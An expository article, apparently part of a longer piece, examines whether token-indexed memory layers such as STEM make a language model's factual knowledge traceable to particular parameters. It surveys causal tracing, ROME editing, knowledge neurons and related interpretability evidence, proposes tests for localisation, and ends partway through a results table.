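# Whether memory slots tied to tokens make a language model's knowledge traceable to particular parameters

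## How feed-forward layers store information, and what a token-indexed memory changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all current ones are transformers. Training a model to predict text also teaches it facts. For example, after "The capital of Spain is", a trained model will usually rank "Madrid" first. A fact here means a subject, a relation and an object, in this case Spain, capital, Madrid. The fact must be stored somewhere in the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can tell where just by looking at them. Since 2025 several research groups have built transformers with an unusual addition, a table that holds one learned vector for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Anyone can see which vector belongs to "Spain". Some of the groups conclude that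 the model's knowledge about Spain is now traceable too, which is a stronger claim than being able to identify the word's vector.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle; the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J have about 50,000. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer names are split into several. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*).

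The first step is a lookup. Each token has a vector in an embedding table, and the model copies that vector into the token's position. From then on the position has a hidden state, a vector that changes from layer to layer. A transformer layer consists of attention followed by a feed-forward layer, and each of them adds an update:

hidden state after = hidden state before + attention update + feed-forward update

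Attention and feed-forward layers only add to the hidden state, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything those layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of vectors derived from their hidden states. The hidden state at "Spain" can therefore include information from "capital" in "The capital of Spain is", but not in "Country: Spain. Capital:", where the relation comes after the subject. In both prompts, the model predicts "Madrid" at the last token, "is" or the colon,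 so attention must carry whatever the parameters supply at "Spain" to that position.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are a natural place to look for stored facts.

### Inside a feed-forward layer

The original transformer used two matrices in each feed-forward layer. Many current models use a gated version with three, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. The variant called SwiGLU, found in Meta's Llama 3 among others, computes

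y = W_d ( SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x) )

Here x is the hidden state, y is the update, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix W_u, the up-projection, turns x into a longer vector, typically two to four times as long, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). W_g, the gate projection, produces a second vector of the same length. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive entries of this second vector almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. W_d, the down-projection, maps the product of the two vectors back to the length of the hidden state.

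Each entry of the long vector is a hidden unit. For example, if the up-projection gives a unit 3 and the gate projection gives it 2, its activation is 3 times SiLU(2), or about 5.3. The unit then adds 5.3 times its own column of W_d to the hidden state. If the gate projection gives −4 instead, SiLU returns about −0.07 and the activation shrinks to about −0.2, so the unit has little effect. If the gate stays at 2 and the up-projection gives −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the unit subtracts 5.3 times its column. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out this sign flip, which lets the same unit add a concept to the hidden state in one context and remove it in another.

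Shazeer gave the three-matrix layers 2,048 units instead of 3,072, so that they had as many parameters as the two-matrix layers. On held-out text, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, against 1.677 for the model with the ordinary layer. He did not explain the improvement.

### Keys and values

Most later work on stored facts builds on a reading of the two-matrix layer by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each hidden unit i has a key k_i, its row of the first matrix, and a value v_i, its column of the second. The layer's output is then

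y = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

The dot product k_i · x measures how well the hidden state x matches the key k_i. The function f sets poor matches to zero, and a stronger match adds more of the corresponding value to the output. A layer with 4,096 units therefore amounts to a memory with 4,096 entries.

To find out what the entries contain, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They retrieved the 25 training passages that best matched each key and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer matched passages ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer matched passages about television shows.

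The evidence for the values is weaker. Multiplying a value by the model's output vectors gives a ranking of next tokens, and Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token was the one that had actually followed the key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, which is still low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. Some units near the top of the network can therefore fairly be described as recognising a pattern and predicting the word that follows it. In the lower layers, the evidence for the keys is much stronger than for the values, and the researchers suspect that these layers may use a representation that the output vectors cannot decode.

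In a gated layer, a unit's key consists of two rows, one in W_u and one in W_g, and its activation depends on the product of the input's matches with both. Gerstner and Schütze found many units whose two rows are nearly perpendicular yet seem to represent the same concept, as if the input were being checked for that concept twice.

### Why an ordinary unit has no label

It is hard to identify a unit whose key matches "Spain" and whose value promotes "Madrid", because the key is compared with a hidden state rather than with the token itself. That hidden state mixes the embedding of "Spain" with whatever attention brought from other positions and whatever earlier layers added. The same key may therefore match "Spain" after "capital of", fail to match it in a football report, and match a different token whose hidden state points in a similar direction. The architecture doesn't determine what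 a unit represents, so researchers have to infer it from examples.

The examples that activate a key often don't share one clear meaning. One key in the fifth layer of the 2020 model responded mostly to passages ending in "press", and these included pressing a button, a wrestling move and the news media. It also responded to a passage that ended in "news" and did not contain "press". Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The cause hardly matters for tracing a fact, but a popular explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features must share units. Barez and colleagues note that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perfectly separate feature directions would make units polysemantic even if the features did not outnumber the dimensions.

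In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 units from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and looked at the ten texts that activated each one most. Eight units tracked a concept, six tracked a surface pattern such as a particular word, and 36 showed no clear pattern. This seems to contradict the earlier result, which found a pattern for every key. Part of the difference is probably that the 2020 study counted a pattern if it appeared in just three of 25 passages. The models also differ in size and design. The finding that most units are uninterpretable is provisional, because it relies on a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors.

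Even if each unit had a perfectly clear meaning, a prediction would still be hard to trace because many units act at once. In the 2020 model, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 units in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top token of any single unit. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives the example of "The cat is much bigger", which the model continues with "than". About 1,200 components contribute to that prediction in a conventional model, compared with about 15 in a model trained to be legible, although other predictions in the legible model still involve hundreds.

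### One row per token

A token-indexed memory replaces matching with lookup. The model uses the current token's number in the vocabulary to select a row of a table, then reads the vector stored there. The choice of row does not depend on context, so "Spain" selects the same row after "capital of", in a football report and in a list of wine regions. No analysis is needed to find which token a row belongs to, because the lookup rule fixes this before training starts and training cannot change it.

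The designs differ in where they put the table. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the up-projection's output with the token's row and keeps the gate and the down-projection. *MemoryLLM* (2026) goes further and trains whole feed-forward layers on context-free token embeddings, with the stated aim of removing "contextual ambiguity". *TIDE* (2026), which adds a context-free token memory, treats both as related designs. Other designs look up an n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive tokens, instead of a single token.

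Every transformer already has one table indexed by token, the embedding table at the bottom. A 2023 study by Geva and colleagues measured how much factual content its rows carry. The researchers converted each vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and calculated what share of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share for the best of a subject's own token embeddings averaged 19 per cent in GPT-2 and 29 per cent in GPT-J. The share for the hidden state at the subject's last token, well up in the network, was close to 50 per cent, and the early feed-forward layers supplied most of the increase.

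A labelled table can hold some factual associations, but the model adds many more elsewhere. In ordinary models, much of this enrichment happens in the feed-forward layers, where STEM and its relatives put their labelled rows. That is a decent reason to expect these rows to hold more factual associations than the old embedding table does, but a row's label is not evidence of what training has put in it.

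### Four claims about Spain

Sadhukhan and colleagues replace the rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany", leave the text alone, and get Berlin where the model used to answer Madrid. They conclude that much factual knowledge is localised in the rows, and that such interventions show "how modular, editable, and attributable that knowledge becomes". Several different claims run together here. For the running example they come to this:

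- The row belongs to the token "Spain".
- The answer "Madrid" is attributable to the row.
- The fact Spain, capital, Madrid is localised in the row.
- The fact is editable through the row.

Each memory row belongs to its token by construction. This is true before training, when the row contains random numbers, and would still be true if the trained row stored only grammatical information.

The answer is attributable if its causes divide in definite shares among named parameters. Ordinary transformers already allow something like this. The hidden state is a sum, so one can split the score for "Madrid" into the parts that different components added, which is how the count of 1,200 contributors was obtained. A labelled row would at least identify one of those parts. In a gated layer, though, the row's value is multiplied by the gate's. If the row supplies a 3 and the gate a 2, the unit's activation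 is 6, and there is no natural way to say how much of the 6 the row contributed, because setting either factor to zero removes all of it. One can adopt a rule for dividing the product, but the shares then depend on the rule.

Localisation also requires the fact to depend on a small, identifiable set of parameters whose removal leaves other facts intact. Removing the row for "Spain" should make the model lose the fact that Madrid is Spain's capital, but not that Lisbon is Portugal's. Strictly, facts about Spain's language and currency should also survive, which is harder to achieve with one row per token because every sentence about Spain uses the same row. Such a design may at best localise knowledge by subject.

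Whether a fact can be traced to particular parameters also depends on the route it takes through the network. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues traced recall in three steps: early feed-forward layers enrich the subject's position with attributes, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention there extracts the matching attribute. They saw this extraction in about 70 per cent of predictions, and the attention parameters themselves often encoded the link between subject and attribute. If a model with token-indexed rows works similarly, part of the link from Spain to Madrid lies in weights outside those rows. The model must also complete "Madrid is the capital of" without reading the row for "Spain", because that token does not occur in the prompt.

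Editability is the easiest of these properties to demonstrate, but it is the weakest evidence about storage. It requires only that altering chosen parameters changes the answer, whether or not they held the fact before. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places in a model could work as well as adjusting the whole model, and concluded that a successful edit gives "little to no evidence" about where a behaviour is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned against using edits on their own to confirm a location. Nor does locating a mechanism ensure that it can be edited. Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism, and confirming its causal role, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A row could hold the fact about Madrid and still be hard to rewrite cleanly,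 or it could be edited to produce Berlin without ever having held Madrid. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the model loses when the row for "Spain" is removed.

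## What attempts to locate facts in ordinary models have shown

Since 2021, researchers have been removing, restoring and rewriting parts of ordinary transformers to find out where facts are stored. These parts have no labels, so researchers had to infer each location from experiments. Later work has often found that an experiment supported less than its designers thought. Most of these objections also apply to models whose memory rows are labeled with tokens.

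### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
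2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one position and one layer, with its saved clean value. The layers above then run as usual.

The measure of interest is how much the single restored state helps:

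indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching. Other versions add no noise and instead copy activations from a prompt about a different subject.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt were expected to matter, and did, but the early effect at the subject was a surprise. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6.

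The two sites also appear in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both in all four models it traces, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But the early site varies in depth and sharpness. In *Moir* (2026), the effect peaks at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, is most concentrated in Qwen3 and spreads most widely in OLMo2.

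Tracing finds a temporary hidden state, whose contents could have come from any layer below. Because the noise hid the subject's identity, restoring the state may bring back the identity of the Space Needle, the fact that it stands in Seattle, or both. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment. They restored a state as before but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no such difference. The middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to help the model get from a recognised subject to an answer.

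### Rewriting one matrix

If those layers store facts, it should be possible to write a new fact into one of them. ROME (rank-one model editing), from the same paper, does this by changing the down-projection W of a single feed-forward layer. It treats W as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. The key is the layer's whole activation vector, so this picture is coarser than the one with a key for each hidden unit. The edit has three steps.

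1. Find the key. The researchers run the model on the subject after 50 short random openings and average the activations at the subject's last token. The result is k\*.
2. Find the value. They search for an output vector v\* that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle stays a tower.
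3. Write the pair into the matrix:

W_new = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys to limit the damage to other memories. The edit is local in that it changes only one matrix, but in GPT-2 XL that matrix has about ten million entries, and the update can alter all of them.

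To evaluate such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. One record asks the model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects for which the old object is still right, and counts how often the model still prefers it. For GPT-2 XL the scores, in per cent, were:

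| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons (see below) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Of these methods, only ROME did well in all three columns. It also worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the same location that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm that these layers store the facts.

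### Tracing does not predict where editing works

The agreement held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and three colleagues checked whether it also held for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and applied ROME to each fact separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is large.

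A layer's tracing effect did not predict how well editing that layer would change a fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet editing inside that range still changed them.

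Hase and colleagues got much the same result with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with other editing methods, and with GPT-2 XL. This suggests that the result was not just due to ROME's high average score, which was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last and so might have left little for tracing to predict. They also tried tasks that should depend more on where the original fact is, such as erasing or strengthening it. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance, and that was in an artificial task that copied the set-up of tracing, including its noise.

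Their tentative explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can then override what other layers supply. On this view, tracing may still correctly locate the information.

One example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) suggests what overriding might look like. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL, then decoded the hidden state after every layer to see which next tokens ranked highest. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the top ten tokens appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its old location, the new answer should have appeared at a similar depth. This is a single example, but anyone with an edited model can repeat the check.

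### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in individual hidden units, which they call neurons. They gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is \_\_". For each unit, they raised the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded at each step. They selected the units with high totals, then kept only those that recurred across different wordings of the fact.

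The selection by Dai and colleagues left about four units per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 units on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. The number of units is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five. Setting the units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, which would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. Doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. When they rewrote the units' values to insert a different object, the new object became the top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none for randomly chosen units. The selected units clearly influence the answer, but on average the right answer keeps most of its probability without them.

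In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar and found one unit in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, grammar was about as localised as facts. Switching off the plural unit made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which isn't plural but is more common before plural nouns. Such edits changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

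Grammar is localised too, but this doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, since the same layers could hold both. Their tests of ROME cast more doubt on the idea of a stored fact. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits work in only one direction. The toothache result is harder to explain, because the direction stayed the same and only the wording of the subject changed. Rows that belong to tokens could easily hold patterns like this, which are tied to a word.

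*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons don't store facts at all. It applies the attribution method to 20 prompts and finds eight units that recur in at least 16 of them, although the answers range from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting the 20 highest-ranked units for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that these units promote common function words, which makes the factual answer less likely. The test covered only 20 prompts and one layer, so it is weak evidence against the whole approach, and Dai and colleagues saw almost no such overlap between relations. It does show that a unit with a high attribution score can make the right answer less likely.

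### Newer searches for separate units

Tracing, ROME and knowledge neurons are history by now, and recent work has mostly moved to other candidates. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned features:

x ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The autoencoder's ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and its training favours having few features active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning even where the model's own units have several. Ye and colleagues compared these features with plain feed-forward units on a standard set of tests. In one test, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict where else the feature will be active. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder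 features scored 0.78 and plain units 0.71. Units in an untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.68. Ye's annotator also examined 50 autoencoder features by eye and found no clear pattern in 35, about as many as among the plain units.

Transcoders are networks trained to imitate a whole feed-forward layer. In one comparison, only 3 per cent of transcoder features closely matched a unit in the original layer, and 66 per cent matched none. The transcoder may have separated mixed units into their parts, or it may have invented features that the layer doesn't use, and the comparison doesn't show which. Either way, finding a feature that is active for Spain would not show which parameters hold the fact that Madrid is its capital.

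Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, returned to ordinary units with the more modest aim of finding a unit for each subject instead of each fact. For each person or place, they ran many prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and picked the unit that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these "entity cells" were in the first six layers. The one for Spain is unit 5,876 in layer 2.

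Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3 cut the model's score on facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump hardly changed. Of 200 cells, 131 showed a selective effect like this. Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated a cell at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among the top five predictions in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated another subject's cell. They chose the best of nine activation strengths for each subject, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the six other models. They claim only that the cells give access to knowledge spread out elsewhere.

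Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, don't look for units at all. (Their "engram" is a general term for a memory trace and has no connection with the n-gram memory called Engram.) They require a trace to be specific to its target, to reproduce the model's internal states, to induce the memory when added, and to erase it when removed. From these requirements they derive a formula for the part of each weight matrix W that belongs to a target:

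W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ describes the directions of the matrix's inputs on target texts, Σ⁻ does the same for reference texts, and † marks a generalised inverse. The formula keeps the part of W that acts on input directions common in the target texts and rare in the reference texts. Subtracting this part, W⁺, from W should erase the target.

Kwon and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget facts about invented authors. Their measure of word-for-word memory fell from 1.0 to 0.03, lower than for any of eight slower methods. On a privacy measure, which compares the edited model with one that never saw the data, their method scored 0.65, while the best of the eight scored 0.95. The traces were strongest in the query and key matrices of attention, which determine how strongly the model attends to each token, and in the gate projections of the feed-forward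 layers. Erasing only from those matrices worked as well overall as erasing from every matrix.

This matters for STEM because its rows replace neither attention nor the gate. If traces in STEM have a similar layout, much of what the model needs to recall a fact would lie outside the labelled table. The evidence is indirect, though. W⁺ depends only on inputs, so it captures parameters that process a subject as readily as those that supply an answer. It also spans every layer, so it is far from a small set of parameters.

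### Five tests

The experiments so far suggest five tests for any claim that a model stores a fact in particular parameters. For the row that belongs to "Spain" they are:

- Necessity: removing the row destroys the fact Spain, capital, Madrid.
- Sufficiency: transplanting the row carries the fact over to a place that lacked it.
- Specificity: changing the row leaves other facts intact, including others about Spain.
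- Coverage: the model relies on the same row when a prompt rewords the fact or uses another name for the country.
- Baseline: an ordinary model does worse under the same intervention.

If removing the row destroys the fact, the model may need the row only to recognise the subject. Deleting the ordinary embedding of "Spain" would also make the model fail on the capital, because the prompt would no longer name a country. Obama's entity cell may work in the same way. Harsh interventions are also hard to interpret. Multiplying an activation by −3 reverses the unit's contribution instead of removing it, which may produce a hidden state unlike any that later layers received in training. A negative result can also mislead, because removing one layer may change nothing if another layer holds the fact too.

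The result of a sufficiency test depends on what the recipient model already contains. Activating Obama's cell at an "X" works inside a model that knows Obama's biography, so the cell may supply only his identity. Showing that parameters carry a fact would require moving them into a model that lacks it, for example one trained on the same text minus every statement of Spain's capital. The two models would also need compatible internal representations, or the transplant could fail even though the parameters held the fact. Among recent work, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) comes closest to this approach. It distinguishes causal involvement from editable storage and adds weight transplantation to causal tracing, in models that handle images as well as text.

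Specificity tests help distinguish a stored fact from general dependence on a subject. CounterFact measures specificity only partly, because its neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects. An edit to a fact about Paris could leave facts about Marseille unchanged and score perfectly, yet ruin everything else the model knows about Paris. The RAVEL benchmark does test different attributes of the same subject, such as Japan's continent and capital. In the comparison on RAVEL by Ye and colleagues, interventions on autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B left the other attributes unchanged 98.5 per cent of the time, but changed the intended attribute only 0.2 per cent of the time. Because an intervention that does nothing would get a perfect specificity score, the score is meaningful only alongside evidence that the target fact changed.

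Passing the coverage test would suggest that the parameters are tied to the fact rather than to one wording of it. Causal tracing does poorly on this test. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. Token-indexed memories could pass too easily, because CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the subject's exact wording and so would always select the same row. A useful test would have to replace "Spain" with "España", "the Spanish state" or a description that never names the country. Entity cells handle such changes fairly well. Misspellings of Barack Obama and foreign forms of Paris mostly lead to the same unit as the usual name. But the published list also gives one cell for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and one for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Yona and colleagues measured activations at the last token of each name, so these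 units may simply respond to the shared final word.

The baseline test measures how much of a result comes from the special design. Random weights nearly matched trained ones on the summary test, so an impressive number alone is weak evidence. If someone changes a row and the model answers "Berlin", the obvious comparison is an ordinary transformer in which the embedding of "Spain", or its feed-forward activations, is replaced with that of "Germany". If that model also answers "Berlin", the swap doesn't show anything particular to labelled rows. The fact might still be in the row, but this experiment could not show it. The ordinary model should have similar size and training, and the intervention on it should cover as many layers and get as much tuning, because a weak baseline can make any design look good.

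## How STEM gives each token its own feed-forward vector

Sadhukhan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, released STEM (Scaling Transformers with Embedding Modules) in January 2026 and published it later that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Their main aim was to give a model more parameters without more computation per token. A table lookup does this because the model reads only one row per token, however many rows the table has. The token labels on the rows are largely a by-product. In the January abstract, Sadhukhan and colleagues also claimed better interpretability and simple knowledge editing, but they left both out of the abstract in the conference proceedings.

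### From shared experts to private rows

The idea comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. Usually a small trained component, the router, uses the hidden state to pick an expert for each token. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) dropped the router and assigned every token in the vocabulary to an expert before training began. In the main experiments, about 8,000 tokens shared 64 experts, roughly 125 per expert. Perplexity was 23.16, lower than the 24.90 of the ordinary model and the 23.65 of a model with a trained router.

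Which tokens shared an expert hardly mattered. Random assignment gave 23.22, though grouping tokens with similar embeddings was clearly worse, at 23.90. Choosing the expert by position in the text gave 25.07, no better than the ordinary model. The benefit therefore depended on choosing the expert by token, but the tokens sharing an expert did not need to have anything in common. Better predictions from token-indexed parameters are thus weak evidence that those parameters hold a meaningful unit of knowledge.

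*Memory Augmented Language Models through Mixture of Word Experts* (dos Santos, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) came closer to one expert per word by using tens of thousands of smaller experts. Its model selected experts using a separate vocabulary of about a million entries, drawn mostly from names in the database Wikidata. "Mathematician" is a single entry in this vocabulary, although the model otherwise reads it as five pieces. On average, 32 entries still shared an expert. The base model answered 39.4 per cent of questions correctly on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, against 24.2 per cent for an ordinary model that used a similar amount of computation.

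They also ran an early version of the removal test. In a model with one layer of word experts, they switched off the experts for all but the roughly 32,000 most common, least name-like entries. The TriviaQA score fell from 35.1 to 25.6, close to the ordinary model's level. They fine-tuned the model separately in each condition, so the rest of the network could adapt to the missing experts, but it did not make up the loss. Switching off the expert for "Taft" also changed the model's answer to who followed William Taft as US president, from Woodrow Wilson to James Garfield.

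Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that at least part of the knowledge needed for some questions is stored in the deactivated experts. This is plausible, since the ordinary embedding of "Taft" was still in place and the model had not lost the name altogether. But Garfield is a president too, and the expert may have only helped the model identify Taft more precisely, with later layers then using that to find his successor. The published examples were hand-picked, and they don't include other questions about Taft or the effect of switching off the expert for a different word in the same question.

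Google's Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops, takes a lighter approach called per-layer embeddings, which gives each token a vector in every layer instead of a network. These vectors can be stored in ordinary memory outside the graphics chip, so the version with 8 billion parameters needs room on the chip for only about 4 billion, according to Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025) in *Introducing Gemma 3n*. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the two smallest Gemma 4 models keep the design. Raschka's *per layer embeddings* describes how each layer uses the vector. The usual attention and feed-forward updates come first, then the resulting hidden state gates the token's vector, and a projection turns the product into a third update. The vectors are short, with 256 entries in the larger Gemma 3n model, compared with 16,384 hidden units in a feed-forward layer.

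Part of each vector in Gemma comes from the private table and part from a shared projection of the token's main embedding. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search, keeps the projection and drops the table. Its results improved slightly without the table, probably because images and video have no rows in it. This is little evidence about factual recall in text, but the projection shows that a vector can depend on the token alone without being stored in parameters that belong to that token.

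### The STEM layer

STEM uses a full-length vector and puts it inside the feed-forward layer instead of beside it:

y = W_d ( SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ U[t] )

Here t is the number of the current token and U is a table with one row per token and one column per hidden unit. Each STEM layer has its own table. The only change from the SwiGLU layer is that U[t] replaces W_u x. For hidden unit 7, for example, entry 7 of the token's row replaces the match between x and a key in W_u.

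The parameters that belong only to the token "Spain" are its rows in the STEM tables, its input embedding and its output vector. All tokens share the attention parameters and each STEM layer's gate projection and down-projection. They also share the other feed-forward layers, which are the majority because STEM by default changes only every third one.

The row for "Madrid" contains one number for each hidden unit, not a direction that stands for that token. Each number scales a column of the down-projection, W_d, and every other token uses the same columns. Sadhukhan and colleagues call the rows address vectors because they select from a memory whose contents lie in the down-projection. On their reading, a row is more like a list of which shared entries to read, and how strongly, than the place where a fact is stored.

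Training does give some reason to expect knowledge about Spain to collect in the row. If L is the prediction error, the signal that reaches the row is

∂L/∂U[t] = Σ_p SiLU(W_g x_p) ⊙ ( W_dᵀ ∂L/∂y_p )

where the sum runs only over positions p at which token t occurs. The row for "Spain" therefore learns from text in which "Spain" appears, and from what follows it. The sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" trains the row for "Madrid" to help predict "Spain", but it doesn't train the row for "Spain" to help predict "Madrid". The shared matrices receive signals from the same passages at the same time, however, and nothing in the training objective favours storing a fact in the row over storing it in them.

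### Why context enters through the gate

Since the row is the same in every sentence, the gate is the only part of a STEM layer that receives the hidden state. Without it the layer would add an identical vector at every occurrence of "Spain". The obvious alternative is to keep the up-projection and replace the gate:

y = W_d ( SiLU(U[t]) ⊙ (W_u x) )

Context still reaches this layer, but in a much weaker form. For a given token, SiLU(U[t]) is a list of constants, so the whole layer reduces to one fixed matrix multiplied by x. The gate therefore cannot suppress a unit in one kind of sentence and let it through in another. In STEM proper, SiLU acts on W_g x, so it can suppress a unit after "currency of" and let it through after "capital of".

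Sadhukhan and colleagues tried both versions in a model with 350 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They averaged accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They single out two of these, ARC-Challenge (hard questions from school science) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), as needing the most outside knowledge.

| Model | Total parameters | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Average of eight |
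| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.37 billion | 30.55 | 34.80 | 49.72 |
| Hash layers | 1.22 billion | 36.33 | 39.26 | 50.58 |
| STEM (row replaces up-projection) | 1.14 billion | 32.68 | 33.00 | 50.90 |
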